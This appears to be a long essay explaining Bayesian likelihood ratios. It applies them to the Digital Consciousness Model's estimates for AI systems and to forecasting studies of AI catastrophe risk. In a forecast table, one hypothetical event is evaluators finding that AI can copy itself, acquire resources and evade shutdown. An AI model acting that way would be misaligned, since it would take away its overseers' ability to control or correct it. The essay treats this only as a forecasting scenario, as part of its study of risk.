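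After 500 readings, 350 of them high, both are almost certain that there is gas, because the sample is too small to distinguish 70% from 71%. After 100,000 readings, 70,000 of them high, Maya's likelihood ratio for gas is about 18,000. Tom, however, now thinks a working detector would almost never produce 70%. He concludes that the readings are not evidence either way and goes back to his prior. If Maya's prior for gas was 1/3 and Tom's was 2/3, their probabilities end up about a third apart, and further readings can't make them agree.

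In the model, each person expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any standard model in which people would eventually agree, some arbitrarily small uncertainty about the likelihoods prevents agreement. Not every small uncertainty has this effect. In a standard version of the problem, disagreement persists if the probability people give to a frequency falls slowly as it gets further from what they expect, so that large surprises remain fairly plausible, but not if it falls as quickly as the tails of a normal curve.

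The theorem means that agreement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't make lasting disagreement likely in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that people's opinions can stay very close for long periods before separating, as Maya's and Tom's do from the first few readings until they have seen tens of thousands. Few real disputes involve that much data of one kind. More often, people have too little evidence to agree on how to interpret it.

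Too much evidence of one kind can also weaken the case for a conclusion. In another of their examples, traces of nuclear material at three sites would strongly suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country would suggest that the measurements were wrong.

### Repeated and copied evidence

Repeated inspections can have a similar effect. Suppose the same inspectors examine the machine three times and find nothing. For the reader who thought Maya and Tom equally likely to be right about inspections, the table compares the correct ratio for a fault with the result of multiplying 0.64 by itself.

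| Clean inspections | Multiplying 0.64 each time | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The first clean report shifts the internal weights, as the first DNA match did in the example of the brother. After that report, if there is a fault, these inspectors are probably bad at finding faults. Their second clean report is therefore weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.91, and their third has a ratio slightly above 1. A clean report from a different team, whose reliability didn't depend on the first team's, would have had a ratio of 0.64 again.

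Good's rule that each new weight must be conditional on the earlier evidence matters even more when some of the evidence is copied. Suppose three news reports each have a likelihood ratio of 4 when considered alone. If they are independent under each hypothesis, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the second and third copy the first, the combined ratio is still 4. A reader with prior odds of 1:10 would reach a posterior of 86% if the reports are independent, but 29% if two are copies.

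Many sources are neither independent nor exact copies. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, give a formula for a simple case. If n normally distributed measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, then on average they are worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Three measurements with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones, so if one typically gives a likelihood ratio of 4, all three together give about 8. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred measurements count as about nine, and adding more can never bring the count above ten. The reporter still has to estimate the correlation, but even a rough estimate is better than treating every source as independent.

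### Evidence that someone chose to show

A likelihood must also take account of how the evidence reached the reader. Suppose the machine's owner wants to sell it and shows a buyer one clean inspection report. If the owner commissioned only that inspection, Maya's ratio of 0.22 is right. But suppose the owner commissioned five independent inspections and would have shown a clean report if any of them produced one. By Maya's figures, the chance of at least one clean report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if there is a fault, and almost 100% if there isn't. The ratio is now 0.67, even though the report is identical.

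Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI makes this problem much worse because it can easily produce convincing results whether or not they are correct. A true claim usually has a high probability of looking convincing, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often false claims look convincing too. As false claims become easier to present convincingly, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

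The main example is software that uses brain recordings to reconstruct what a person was looking at. Its image generator makes realistic pictures even when the recordings contribute almost nothing. Suppose a picture looks realistic 95% of the time if the method works and 90% of the time if it doesn't. A realistic picture then gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06 in favor of the method working. A better test is to use the reconstruction to pick the original image out of 100 candidates. If a working method succeeds 90% of the time and a useless one 1% of the time, success gives a likelihood ratio of 90.

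Even the better test can fail if information leaks into it. In a reanalysis that Kamitani and Shirakawa describe, reconstructions identified the right image about 75% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. But the test compared images using the same features the software had used to build the reconstructions. When researchers compared pixels instead, accuracy dropped to near chance.

They also give an example of selection. A system tends to produce a small range of typical outputs, so a false claim yields a convincing result about 1 time in 50. If a true claim does so 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 45. A viewer who assumes that a false claim had only a one in a million chance of yielding the result would put the ratio at 900,000. If the researchers also tried 20 analyses and reported only the best, a false claim would yield at least one convincing result with probability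 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to about 2.7. Extra attempts also help a true claim, but this can raise the ratio only to about 3.

Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between imagined and actual evidence "phantom evidence". Its size depends on what the viewer assumes. They acknowledge that a competent evaluator would never use the one-in-a-million figure, and that there is often no unique way to count how many analyses researchers could have tried. Their remedy is still useful. Researchers should run the whole procedure, including picking the best result, on data in which the effect is absent, and report how often something convincing appears. Polishing the result adds no evidence, and neither does asking another AI model to judge it, unless that model has independent information.

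### Combining several people's judgements

People who can't share all their evidence need some way to combine their conclusions. Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule called upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a person's probability. If one person's probability is p and another's is q, both should adopt:

p × q / [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)]

This amounts to multiplying their odds. Suppose two engineers each start with a 10% probability that a machine has a fault. Each then sees evidence that is four times as probable if there is a fault as if there isn't, and reports a posterior of 31%. The table shows the result of each method if they saw different evidence and if they saw the same photograph.

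| Method | Different evidence | Same photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the posteriors | 31% | 31% |
| Upco | 16% | 16% |
| Multiplying the shared prior odds by both ratios | 64% | 64% |
| Combining the evidence itself | 64% | 31% |

Upco makes both engineers less worried than they were after seeing their own evidence, even though all the evidence points to a fault. It counts the low prior twice, as multiplying Jane's and James's posterior odds did. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) shows that upco correctly adds another person's evidence to yours if your evidence and theirs are independent under each hypothesis and they began with a uniform prior, which is 50% when there are two hypotheses. If they began with any other prior, you have to know it and divide it out.

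Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that people often reveal their prior by saying what they used to think and what they think now. An engineer who says "I thought it was 10%, and now I think it's 31%" has in effect reported a likelihood ratio of 4. Giving both numbers takes hardly longer than giving the posterior alone.

Easwaran and colleagues offer upco only as a shortcut. They accept that the correct method is to treat the other person's probability as evidence, as Lund and Iyer's juror treats an expert's statement, but this requires an opinion about everything the other person might say. They also describe ways to adjust upco when people share background knowledge. Without these adjustments, upco is risky for rare events, where people usually share a low prior.

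In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) propose combining the evidence before calculating a probability. In their example, Ahmed has seen a coin land heads in 30 of 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen it land heads in 3 of 10. Both estimate a 30% chance of heads on the next toss. If they saw different tosses, together they have 33 heads in 110 tosses. If Beatrice's 10 tosses were among Ahmed's 100, they have 30 heads in 100.

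Ahmed and Beatrice both estimate 30%, but the amount of evidence behind each estimate affects how much they should change it later. If the next 10 tosses are all heads, heads will make up 65% of the tosses Beatrice has seen but only 36% of those Ahmed has seen. Someone told only that both estimates were 30% couldn't have predicted this difference. Babic and colleagues show that their method agrees with upco when people have independent evidence and a uniform prior.

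Only the evidence-first method gives the right answer in both columns of the table, but it requires people to describe their evidence and identify which parts of it they share. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a case where this may be impossible. Two workers who sort chicks by sex can't explain how they do it. One is 70% confident that a chick is male, and the other is 90% confident. They may be responding to different features of the chick. If half of all chicks are male and the workers' cues are independent, their combined probability is about 95%. If they use the same cues, it should be lower. Only a record of how often the two make the same mistakes could show how much their judgements overlap.

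Babic and colleagues accept that when the evidence is unavailable, their method is only a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable. Multiplying ratios is then the best of the simpler methods, as long as each person says what their ratio is based on. That lets a listener leave out duplicates, even if nobody can list every observation.

### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

All these methods assume that people can say how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay prompted by arguments about AI risk, suggests that most of the effort in updating goes into judging these probabilities. To do so, someone must understand a hypothesis well enough to reason as if they lived in a world where it was true. This is easy when the hypothesis is that a coin is biased or a patient is sick, because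 a world where that is true looks almost exactly like ours. It is much harder when the hypothesis is another person's theory of how advanced AI will develop.

People also need at least one specific hypothesis, and preferably two, that could explain most of what they have seen. A detective who has no idea how anyone could have committed a murder can't say how probable a clue would be if a particular suspect did it. Without such a hypothesis, calling a clue evidence for or against someone can be misleading. The essay suggests this is why murder mysteries so often depend on finding the weapon or the time of death.

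The essay also warns against counting one surprise several times. Suppose someone's theory of AI made it unlikely that developers could control a language model as capable as GPT-4 by training it on human feedback. When that method worked better than expected, it was evidence against the theory. Later successes with other ways of steering the same models should count for much less, because most theories would predict that those methods would work once the first one had. Someone who remembers only that each new paper seemed to be evidence against the theory may end up with a very large combined ratio that comes from a single observation.

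The essay argues that none of this requires a prior, since people can work with likelihood ratios and leave the rest to prediction markets and events. This is right for hypotheses that make definite predictions, but a broad hypothesis such as "AI development will go badly" still needs weights for the different ways it could come true.

When people disagree about whether something is evidence, the essay recommends that they specify which observation makes which outcome more probable than which alternative, and explain why. Maya and Tom could begin by asking where a fault might be hidden and whether the inspector opened that part of the machine.

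## Likelihood ratios for consciousness in AI systems

Maya and Tom can take the machine apart and look for the fault, but nobody can check in a similar way whether an AI system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as feelings or sensations. Experts don't agree on what would count as evidence. For example, theories differ widely on how much it matters whether a system is made of living cells.

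In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), a detailed attempt to report this evidence with likelihood ratios. The paper assesses humans, chickens, the leading language models of 2024, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts.

| System | Likelihood ratio for consciousness | Posterior from a prior of 1/6 |
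|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.33 | 85% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 49% |
| 2024 language models | 0.43 | 8% |
| ELIZA | 0.05 | 0.6% |

On these figures, the evidence favours consciousness in humans and chickens. It counts against consciousness in both AI systems, but much less strongly for language models than for ELIZA.

### Indicators, features and stances

The model starts from 206 indicators, which are fairly specific properties a system may have, such as being made of carbon-based molecules or doing well on a set of abstract visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, including biological similarity, self-modelling and intelligence.

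Seventy subfeatures sit between the indicators and the features, which stops a large group of similar indicators from dominating. For example, an assessment of a system's command of language might include 20 tests of grammar and only two of meaning. Grouping them into a grammar subfeature and a meaning subfeature keeps the grammar tests from outweighing the others.

How much each feature matters depends on the stance, a view about what indicates consciousness. Some of the 13 stances are scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for instance, links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are informal, such as judging a system by how much it seems like a person.

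Sixteen experts estimated the probability that the language models had various indicators, although only six answered every question. Two experts did the same for chickens. Shiller and colleagues supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA themselves, because they thought these would be uncontroversial. The model averages the experts' probabilities and uses the averages to draw hundreds of random sets of indicators. An indicator with an average probability of 0.8 is present in about 80% of the sets. Running the model on every set produces a range of posteriors for each stance.

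Every system starts with the same prior of 1/6, so any difference between the posteriors comes from the indicators. Shiller and colleagues chose this figure partly because a very high or very low prior would have made the posteriors closer together and their differences harder to see.

### Turning judgements into ratios

Each link in the model has two settings, support and demandingness. Support is how many times more probable a feature is in a conscious system than in a non-conscious one. Demandingness is how rare the feature is among non-conscious systems. Both have nine levels. On the positive side, "weak", "moderate", "strong" and "overwhelming" stand for 1.5, 3, 8 and 50.

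*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness*, a blog post explaining the model, gives some of the settings. One stance, attention schema theory, links consciousness to a system's model of its own attention. On this stance, self-modelling is strongly demanding and gives strong support. The calculation then goes as follows:

- A demandingness of 8 means that the odds of a non-conscious system having the feature are 1:8, a probability of 11%.
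- The support of 8 becomes 24, because the model triples support for strongly demanding features.
- Multiplying odds of 1:8 by 24 gives 3:1, so a conscious system has the feature with a probability of 75%.
- Finding the feature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.11, or about 6.7. Finding that it is absent has a ratio of 0.25/0.89, or about 0.3.

These probabilities are only starting points, since the model puts a spread around each one. Shiller and colleagues list the approximate ratios for several combinations:

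| Support | Demandingness | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | Overwhelming | 45 | 0.1 |
| Overwhelming | Neutral | 2 | 0.04 |
| Strong | Strong | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Weak | Overwhelming | 9.8 | 0.8 |

The neutral row describes a feature that half of non-conscious systems have. Finding it can at most double the odds that a system is conscious, but its absence is strong evidence against consciousness.

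The last row is harder to defend. "Weak support" stands for a ratio of 1.5, but the model first multiplies support by 8 for overwhelmingly demanding features. Without that step, the calculation would give about 1.5. The step makes "weak support" from a very rare feature count for more than "strong support" from a fairly rare one. Shiller and colleagues justify this with the intuition that highly diagnostic features should count for more. But an expert who agreed that a feature gave weak support might be surprised that finding it multiplied the odds by nearly ten.

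The same feature can have very different likelihood ratios on different stances. On the cognitive complexity stance, where the evidence for consciousness is rich and interconnected thinking, intelligence gives moderate support and is strongly demanding, for a ratio of about 4.8. On the biological analogy stance, where the evidence is resemblance to living organisms, its ratio is only about 1.04.

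### Why the authors don't endorse the 8%

Shiller and colleagues write that it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. The figure depends heavily on the prior of 1/6, which they don't claim is correct. With a likelihood ratio of 0.43, a prior of 1% would fall to about 0.4%, and a prior of 50% would fall to 30%. They tentatively endorse the direction and size of each update, and the ranking of the four systems when all have the same prior.

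*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* explains the 85% for humans as the probability that an imaginary Martian would reach. The Martian knows as much as humans do about theories of the mind but nothing about life on Earth. It starts with a 1 in 6 probability that anything it meets is conscious, and then learns only the indicators. Some readers have taken the 85% to mean that the model leaves serious doubt about whether people are conscious, but humans have evidence that the Martian lacks, above all their own experience of being conscious.

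According to the blog post, a reader's prior should also be the probability they would give an arbitrary system that seems worth asking about, before learning anything specific about it. The probability they would give a language model today is not a prior, because they already know that language models can talk, and that is evidence in the model. Few people have considered such a prior, so choosing one is harder than a juror's task.

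Separating the prior from the evidence may also explain a pattern in people's opinions. Language models score highest on the stances where chickens score lowest, and the reverse, so people who are persuaded by the evidence for chickens should tend to doubt that language models are conscious. But according to an informal observation in the blog post, people who believe that one is conscious usually believe the same of the other, probably because some people start with a higher prior for consciousness in everything.

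### How stable the results are

Shiller and colleagues repeated the analysis with priors averaging 10%, 50% and 90%. They used two versions of the 50% prior, one held loosely and the other firmly. The posteriors changed greatly, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same, and so did the direction of the updates, with one exception.

The exception is a stance that links consciousness to repeated loops of processing. On this stance, the evidence raised the probability that language models are conscious when the 50% prior was loose and lowered it when the prior was firm. Shiller and colleagues suspect that uncertainty within the stance had more effect on the loose prior. But they ran the model on one system at a time, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior depends only on the prior's average, which was 50% both times. Random variation between runs seems a more likely cause, especially if the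 evidence was nearly neutral on this stance.

In another test, they merged the categories for 11 of the stances, so that "overwhelming" counted as "strong" and "moderate" counted as "weak". The updates again went in similar directions, but some became much smaller. On global workspace theory, the posterior for humans fell from about 80% to 40%, so the likelihood ratio fell from 20 to about 3.3. The ratio for chickens fell from about 6.6 to 2.1. Since the numbers attached to the categories are themselves judgements, the direction of the evidence is much better supported than its size.

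### Why an average of posteriors has no fixed ratio

A likelihood ratio is useful to readers with different priors only if it stays the same when the prior changes. The overall ratios in the Digital Consciousness Model may change with the prior. Shiller and colleagues describe the overall posterior as an average across stances, weighted by how plausible experts found each stance, and call this step "non-Bayesian". They then divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to get the overall ratio. For language models, the posterior of 8% corresponds to odds of 0.087, and dividing by the prior odds of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.43.

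This division would recover the correct ratio if a single stance had produced the posterior, but it doesn't work for a posterior averaged across stances. For example, the evidence might have a ratio of 10 on one stance and 0.1 on another, with the two stances weighted equally.

| Prior | Posterior with a ratio of 10 | Posterior with a ratio of 0.1 | Average | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
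| 1/6 | 67% | 2% | 34% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 91% | 9% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 99% | 47% | 73% | 0.3 |

Every row uses the same evidence and the same ratio for each stance, yet the evidence seems to favour consciousness for a reader who starts at 1/6 and to count against it for a reader who starts at 90%. When the prior is low, the favourable stance has plenty of room to raise the probability and the unfavourable one has little room to lower it, and the reverse holds when the prior is high. Unless the stances agree exactly, the implied ratio always falls as the prior rises. In this example it falls from about 5 for a tiny prior to about 0.2 for a prior close to certainty.

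A method of combining opinions is called externally Bayesian if updating on shared evidence before combining gives the same result as updating afterward. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) attributes this condition to Madansky. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that averaging probabilities does not meet it.

The condition concerns evidence that everyone interprets in the same way. The stances interpret the indicators differently, but the condition still applies to a change in their shared prior, because moving the prior from 1/6 to 1/2 multiplies every stance's odds by 5, just as new evidence with an agreed likelihood ratio of 5 would. If a method doesn't meet the condition, its overall ratio can therefore change with the prior.

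A weighted average of log-odds, which is a form of log-linear pooling, would solve the problem. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that log-linear pooling is externally Bayesian when the weights add up to 1. As with Jane and James, the average includes the shared prior exactly once. Here the ratios of 10 and 0.1 cancel out, so the combined ratio is 1 for every reader. However, a stance with a ratio close to zero can pull the combined ratio close to zero, even if most other stances disagree.

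Another solution is to treat the stances as scenarios within a composite hypothesis, like the brother and the stranger in the bloodstain example. If the weights within the hypothesis are fixed, the ratio doesn't depend on the prior either. But an analyst would need the probability of the evidence under each stance, not just the ratios. These probabilities are hard to compare when each stance considers a different set of features.

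### Checking the published figures

The likelihood ratio implied by the published figures for humans changes with the prior. A posterior of 85% from a prior of 1/6 implies a ratio of 28. Shiller and colleagues also report that a prior of 50% gives a posterior of 95%, which implies a ratio of 19. Rounding can't explain the difference, since a ratio of 28 would have raised the 50% prior to 97%.

Averaging would make the ratio fall in this way, but it may not be the cause. The 8% reported for language models, for example, is too low to be an equally weighted average of the stances. Their typical posteriors ranged from 2% to 57%, and four of the 13 were above 1/6, so the average must be at least 9.6%. That would make the ratio at least 0.53 instead of 0.43. The 8% seems to be the median of all the stances' runs pooled together. In theory, a median keeps the same ratio at every prior, because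 changing the prior leaves the runs in the same order, so the fall from 28 to 19 for humans remains unexplained.

There are also smaller discrepancies. ELIZA's posterior of 0.6% implies a ratio of 0.03, while the reported 0.05 matches a posterior rounded up to 1%. The 49% posterior for chickens implies a ratio of 4.8, not 4.6. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the evidence, but the calculation isn't precise enough to justify reporting a ratio as 28.33.

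### Using the stances separately

Readers can avoid the problem of combining stances by looking at each one separately. The table converts the lowest and highest typical posteriors that Shiller and colleagues report into likelihood ratios.

| System | Lowest ratio on any stance | Highest ratio on any stance |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.5 | 120 |
| Chickens | 1.25 | 23 |
| 2024 language models | 0.1 | 6.6 |
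| ELIZA | not stated | 0.15 |

All 13 stances give a ratio above 1 for humans and chickens and below 1 for ELIZA, so the direction of the evidence in these cases doesn't depend on the prior or on how the stances are weighted. It is therefore more secure than any of the overall ratios, although the evidence for chickens is very weak on the least favourable stance.

The evidence on language models favours consciousness under the stances concerned with cognitive complexity, resemblance to a person, repeated loops of processing, and states that represent things as good or bad. It counts against consciousness under the other nine, most strongly under those concerned with biology and electromagnetic fields.

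Suppose a company would take precautions on behalf of any system with at least a 10% chance of being conscious. The threshold prior, the lowest prior at which the company would take precautions, is about 21% with the overall likelihood ratio of 0.43. It is 1.7% on the cognitive complexity stance and above 50% on the biological analogy stance. People who disagree about whether to take precautions may therefore need to discuss theories of consciousness more than their priors.

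The choice of weights doesn't settle this disagreement. Shiller and colleagues took theirs from 13 experts, who rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. Two of them gave biological analogy a 0 and three gave it a 9. The average was 5.5, but some of these experts would almost ignore the stance while others would rely on it heavily. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* calls for an app that would let readers enter their own weights and see the resulting ratios. That would be useful if the app combined the stances in a way that didn't depend on the prior.

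### Limits of the model

The model treats the indicators for a subfeature as independent, given whether the subfeature is present. Many indicators are correlated, which can lead to double-counting, though Shiller and colleagues think the subfeatures partly prevent this. The model also draws each indicator separately when it generates random sets of them, so it rarely produces a system with nearly all or nearly none of a related group. This probably makes the results too moderate, while double-counting makes them too extreme, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

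Assuming independence also makes it hard to represent a theory that requires several features together. If consciousness needs both a body and a model of the self, having only one of them should not count as evidence of consciousness, but the Digital Consciousness Model counts each one separately.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) proposes a different Bayesian framework that can represent strict requirements. It arranges theories by the level of organisation they require for consciousness, from outward behaviour to an organism's interaction with its surroundings. If a theory requires a particular physical material, an indicator counts only if the system produces it through that material. Fluent conversation from a computer chip would therefore not count as evidence under a theory that requires living tissue.

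The experts' answers may also reflect their opinions about consciousness. One indicator is whether a system systematically prefers some activities to others. An expert who doubts that machines can be conscious may also doubt that anything a chatbot does counts as a preference. This doubt then enters the model as if it were an observation, and a reader who shares it may count it again in their prior. Shiller and colleagues suggest surveying experts with more varied views and checking whether their answers correlate with their opinions about machine consciousness.

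The 13 stances leave out several existing theories, including panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic property of matter, and theories based on quantum physics. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" to cover theories nobody has thought of yet, but decided against it because they didn't know what prior it should have or what it would predict. This is the usual difficulty with a catch-all hypothesis. They argue that general stances such as biological analogy may capture part of an undiscovered theory. A reader who distrusts all the current theories still has good reason to update less than the published ratios imply.

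The most serious limit is that nobody can test the model's calibration as forensic laboratories test theirs, because there is no set of AI systems whose consciousness or lack of it is already known. Shiller and colleagues instead check that the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA seem sensible. A model that failed this check would deserve little trust, but passing it is weak evidence that the model works for language models, because almost any theory can distinguish a person from a simple script. Language models are harder to assess because they converse fluently but lack biology, a combination found in none of the comparison systems.

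The ratio of 0.43 also applies only to models from 2024, and Shiller and colleagues exclude later reasoning models. They note that *The Economist* used the same model and indicators in an August 2026 article, with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. Later systems need their own ratios, which may increase most under stances that emphasize cognitive complexity and hardly at all under those that require a living body.

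## Presenting evidence about AI catastrophe without a single probability

People who debate whether AI will cause a catastrophe usually state a single probability, often called P(doom). These numbers are posteriors, and they vary widely. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about the risk spend eight weeks finding out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

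Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, many of them recommended by staff at the study's funder. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. The median initial estimate was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned participants.

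In odds, these are 1:999 and 1:3, so the concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics'. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the concerned group's median, and a concerned participant would need a ratio of 1/333 to reach the sceptics' median.

This doesn't mean either group has evidence that strong. If the groups agreed on how probable all the evidence was under each hypothesis, 333 would be the gap between their priors. If they had started from the same prior, it would be the gap between their readings of the evidence. We can't tell which is true from the posteriors alone. The researchers also picked people who disagreed strongly, so the figure doesn't measure the spread of expert opinion in general.

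By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, which reduced the factor from 333 to about 208. The discussion may have contributed little even to this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

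The gap depends heavily on the question. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. The odds differ by a factor of only 1.6. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

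### Which claim is extraordinary

A common rule is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, this means that a claim with low prior odds needs a high likelihood ratio to become probable. The rule is sound, but it doesn't determine which claim is extraordinary.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They also argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

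In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned side carries the burden of proof because it predicts a break with history, and that this may be why it relies on long theoretical arguments. Another accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

A reporter who gives only a likelihood ratio doesn't have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If a piece of evidence is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, a reader who started at 0.1% moves to 0.5%, and one who started at 25% moves to 62.5%. Both can accept the report. They still need to defend their starting points, but that is a separate discussion about history and reference classes.

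### What would move each group

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suggest future events that would change their minds. Nearly all of these events would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated how probable each event was and how probable an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers didn't report likelihood ratios, but readers can calculate a group's ratio for each event from the published figures by dividing the group's odds of catastrophe if the event happens by its original odds of catastrophe.

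| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' probability of the event | Concerned group's probability of the event | Ratio for sceptics | Ratio for concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 10 | 1.0 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 10 | 1.2 |
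| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

In the first row, a war would raise the concerned group's median from 25% to 40% and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both changes roughly double the odds, so the two groups treat the war as equally strong evidence and differ only in their starting probabilities. Percentage points hide this agreement, because the concerned group moves 15 points and the sceptics move only 0.1, which makes the sceptics seem hardly to care.

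In the other rows, the groups disagree about the evidence itself. Finding dangerous abilities in a real system would multiply the sceptics' odds by ten but leave the concerned group's median unchanged, perhaps because its members already expected such abilities. A theoretical solution to alignment would divide the concerned group's odds by about sixteen and leave the sceptics' odds unchanged. Each group would also respond much more if people like themselves changed their minds.

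These ratios are rough because they come from group medians, and a single row may combine the answers of different people. They can also be unstable. The concerned group estimated the probability of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. After about an hour's thought, its median was 17%, which implies a ratio of 0.6. In a ten-minute forecast on much the same question, its median was 37%, which implies a ratio of 1.8. The group's answers therefore don't establish whether this evidence would raise or lower its probability of catastrophe.

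Individual answers are more coherent. The researchers found that the evaluators' test in the second row would reduce disagreement the most, and they illustrate this with two participants, Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, began at 0.20% and would move to 0.22% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and 0.196% if they didn't. Yael, who was concerned, began at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%. The likelihood ratios for a positive finding are therefore 1.1 for Blake and 1.5 for Yael, and those for a negative finding are 0.98 and 0.81.

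Yael's odds are about 148 times Blake's. That ratio would rise to 199 after a positive finding and fall to 123 after a negative one. Both expected a negative finding, so the researchers calculate that the test should reduce the gap between their probabilities by about 5%. Even the best question in the study would leave nearly all the disagreement unresolved, mainly because both participants think the result is weak evidence.

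The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked forecasts from its earlier tournament, in 2022, where superforecasters and experts also disagreed about existential risk. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. This record gives little reason to prefer one group's long-term forecasts over the other's, although faster progress than either expected may itself be evidence about the risk.

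The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a later survey, from May and June 2026, that asked about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. This outcome is less extreme than the one in the 2023 study, so the percentages aren't comparable. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, which makes the odds about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario. Readers who disagree with the experts' average level of worry can still use this factor if they accept the experts' view of how much the speed of progress matters.

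### Trading ratios instead of totals

Some participants in online debates about AI risk have proposed discussing ratios or changes in log-odds instead of total probabilities. In one of their examples, two people start at 80% and 0.2%, see the same evidence, and end at 99% and 5%. The evidence multiplied the first person's odds by about 25 and the second person's by about 26, so they agree almost perfectly about how strong it is, even though their probabilities are still far apart.

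The same arithmetic can describe progress in reducing the risk. Suppose researchers solve an important part of the alignment problem, and an optimist lowers their probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10% while a pessimist lowers theirs from 99% to 98%. The optimist's probability has halved, while the pessimist's has fallen by only about a hundredth. But the odds roughly halve for both, falling to 0.44 of their former value for the optimist and 0.49 for the pessimist. The two roughly agree on the size of the advance and disagree about how much work remains.

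One reply is that posteriors are still useful for finding disagreements. If someone says they have a 62% chance of being murdered this year, a listener who knows the murder rate should ask why. They may answer that one of their two closest friends was murdered, and that they treat this as a sample of everyone's risk. Hearing the posterior lets the listener discover that the speaker has misread what the murder shows. An extreme P(doom) can prompt the same kind of question. Predicting how someone will act also requires knowing their posterior, but neither use is a reason to publish the posterior alone.

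Hardly any reports about AI catastrophe state likelihood ratios. The institute's 2023 study and 2026 survey give probabilities of catastrophe under different conditions, so readers have to calculate the ratios themselves. The Digital Consciousness Model does publish ratios, but for a different question.

Using the vocabulary of ratios isn't enough, as a forecast from 2025 shows. The forecaster listed 11 reassuring claims about AI, such as that alignment is solvable, and multiplied the probabilities that each would fail to get a 37.5% chance of doom. That seemed too high, so the forecaster applied several "Bayes factors", which together divided the odds by about 17 and lowered the probability to 3.38%. The factors were based on the long history of failed predictions of the end of the world, the low estimates of superforecasters, and the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials.

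In 2026 the forecaster called this approach completely wrong. Most people who predicted doom had no expertise in what they feared, so their failures are weak evidence about warnings from leading AI researchers. Officials may have stayed silent for political reasons. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did.

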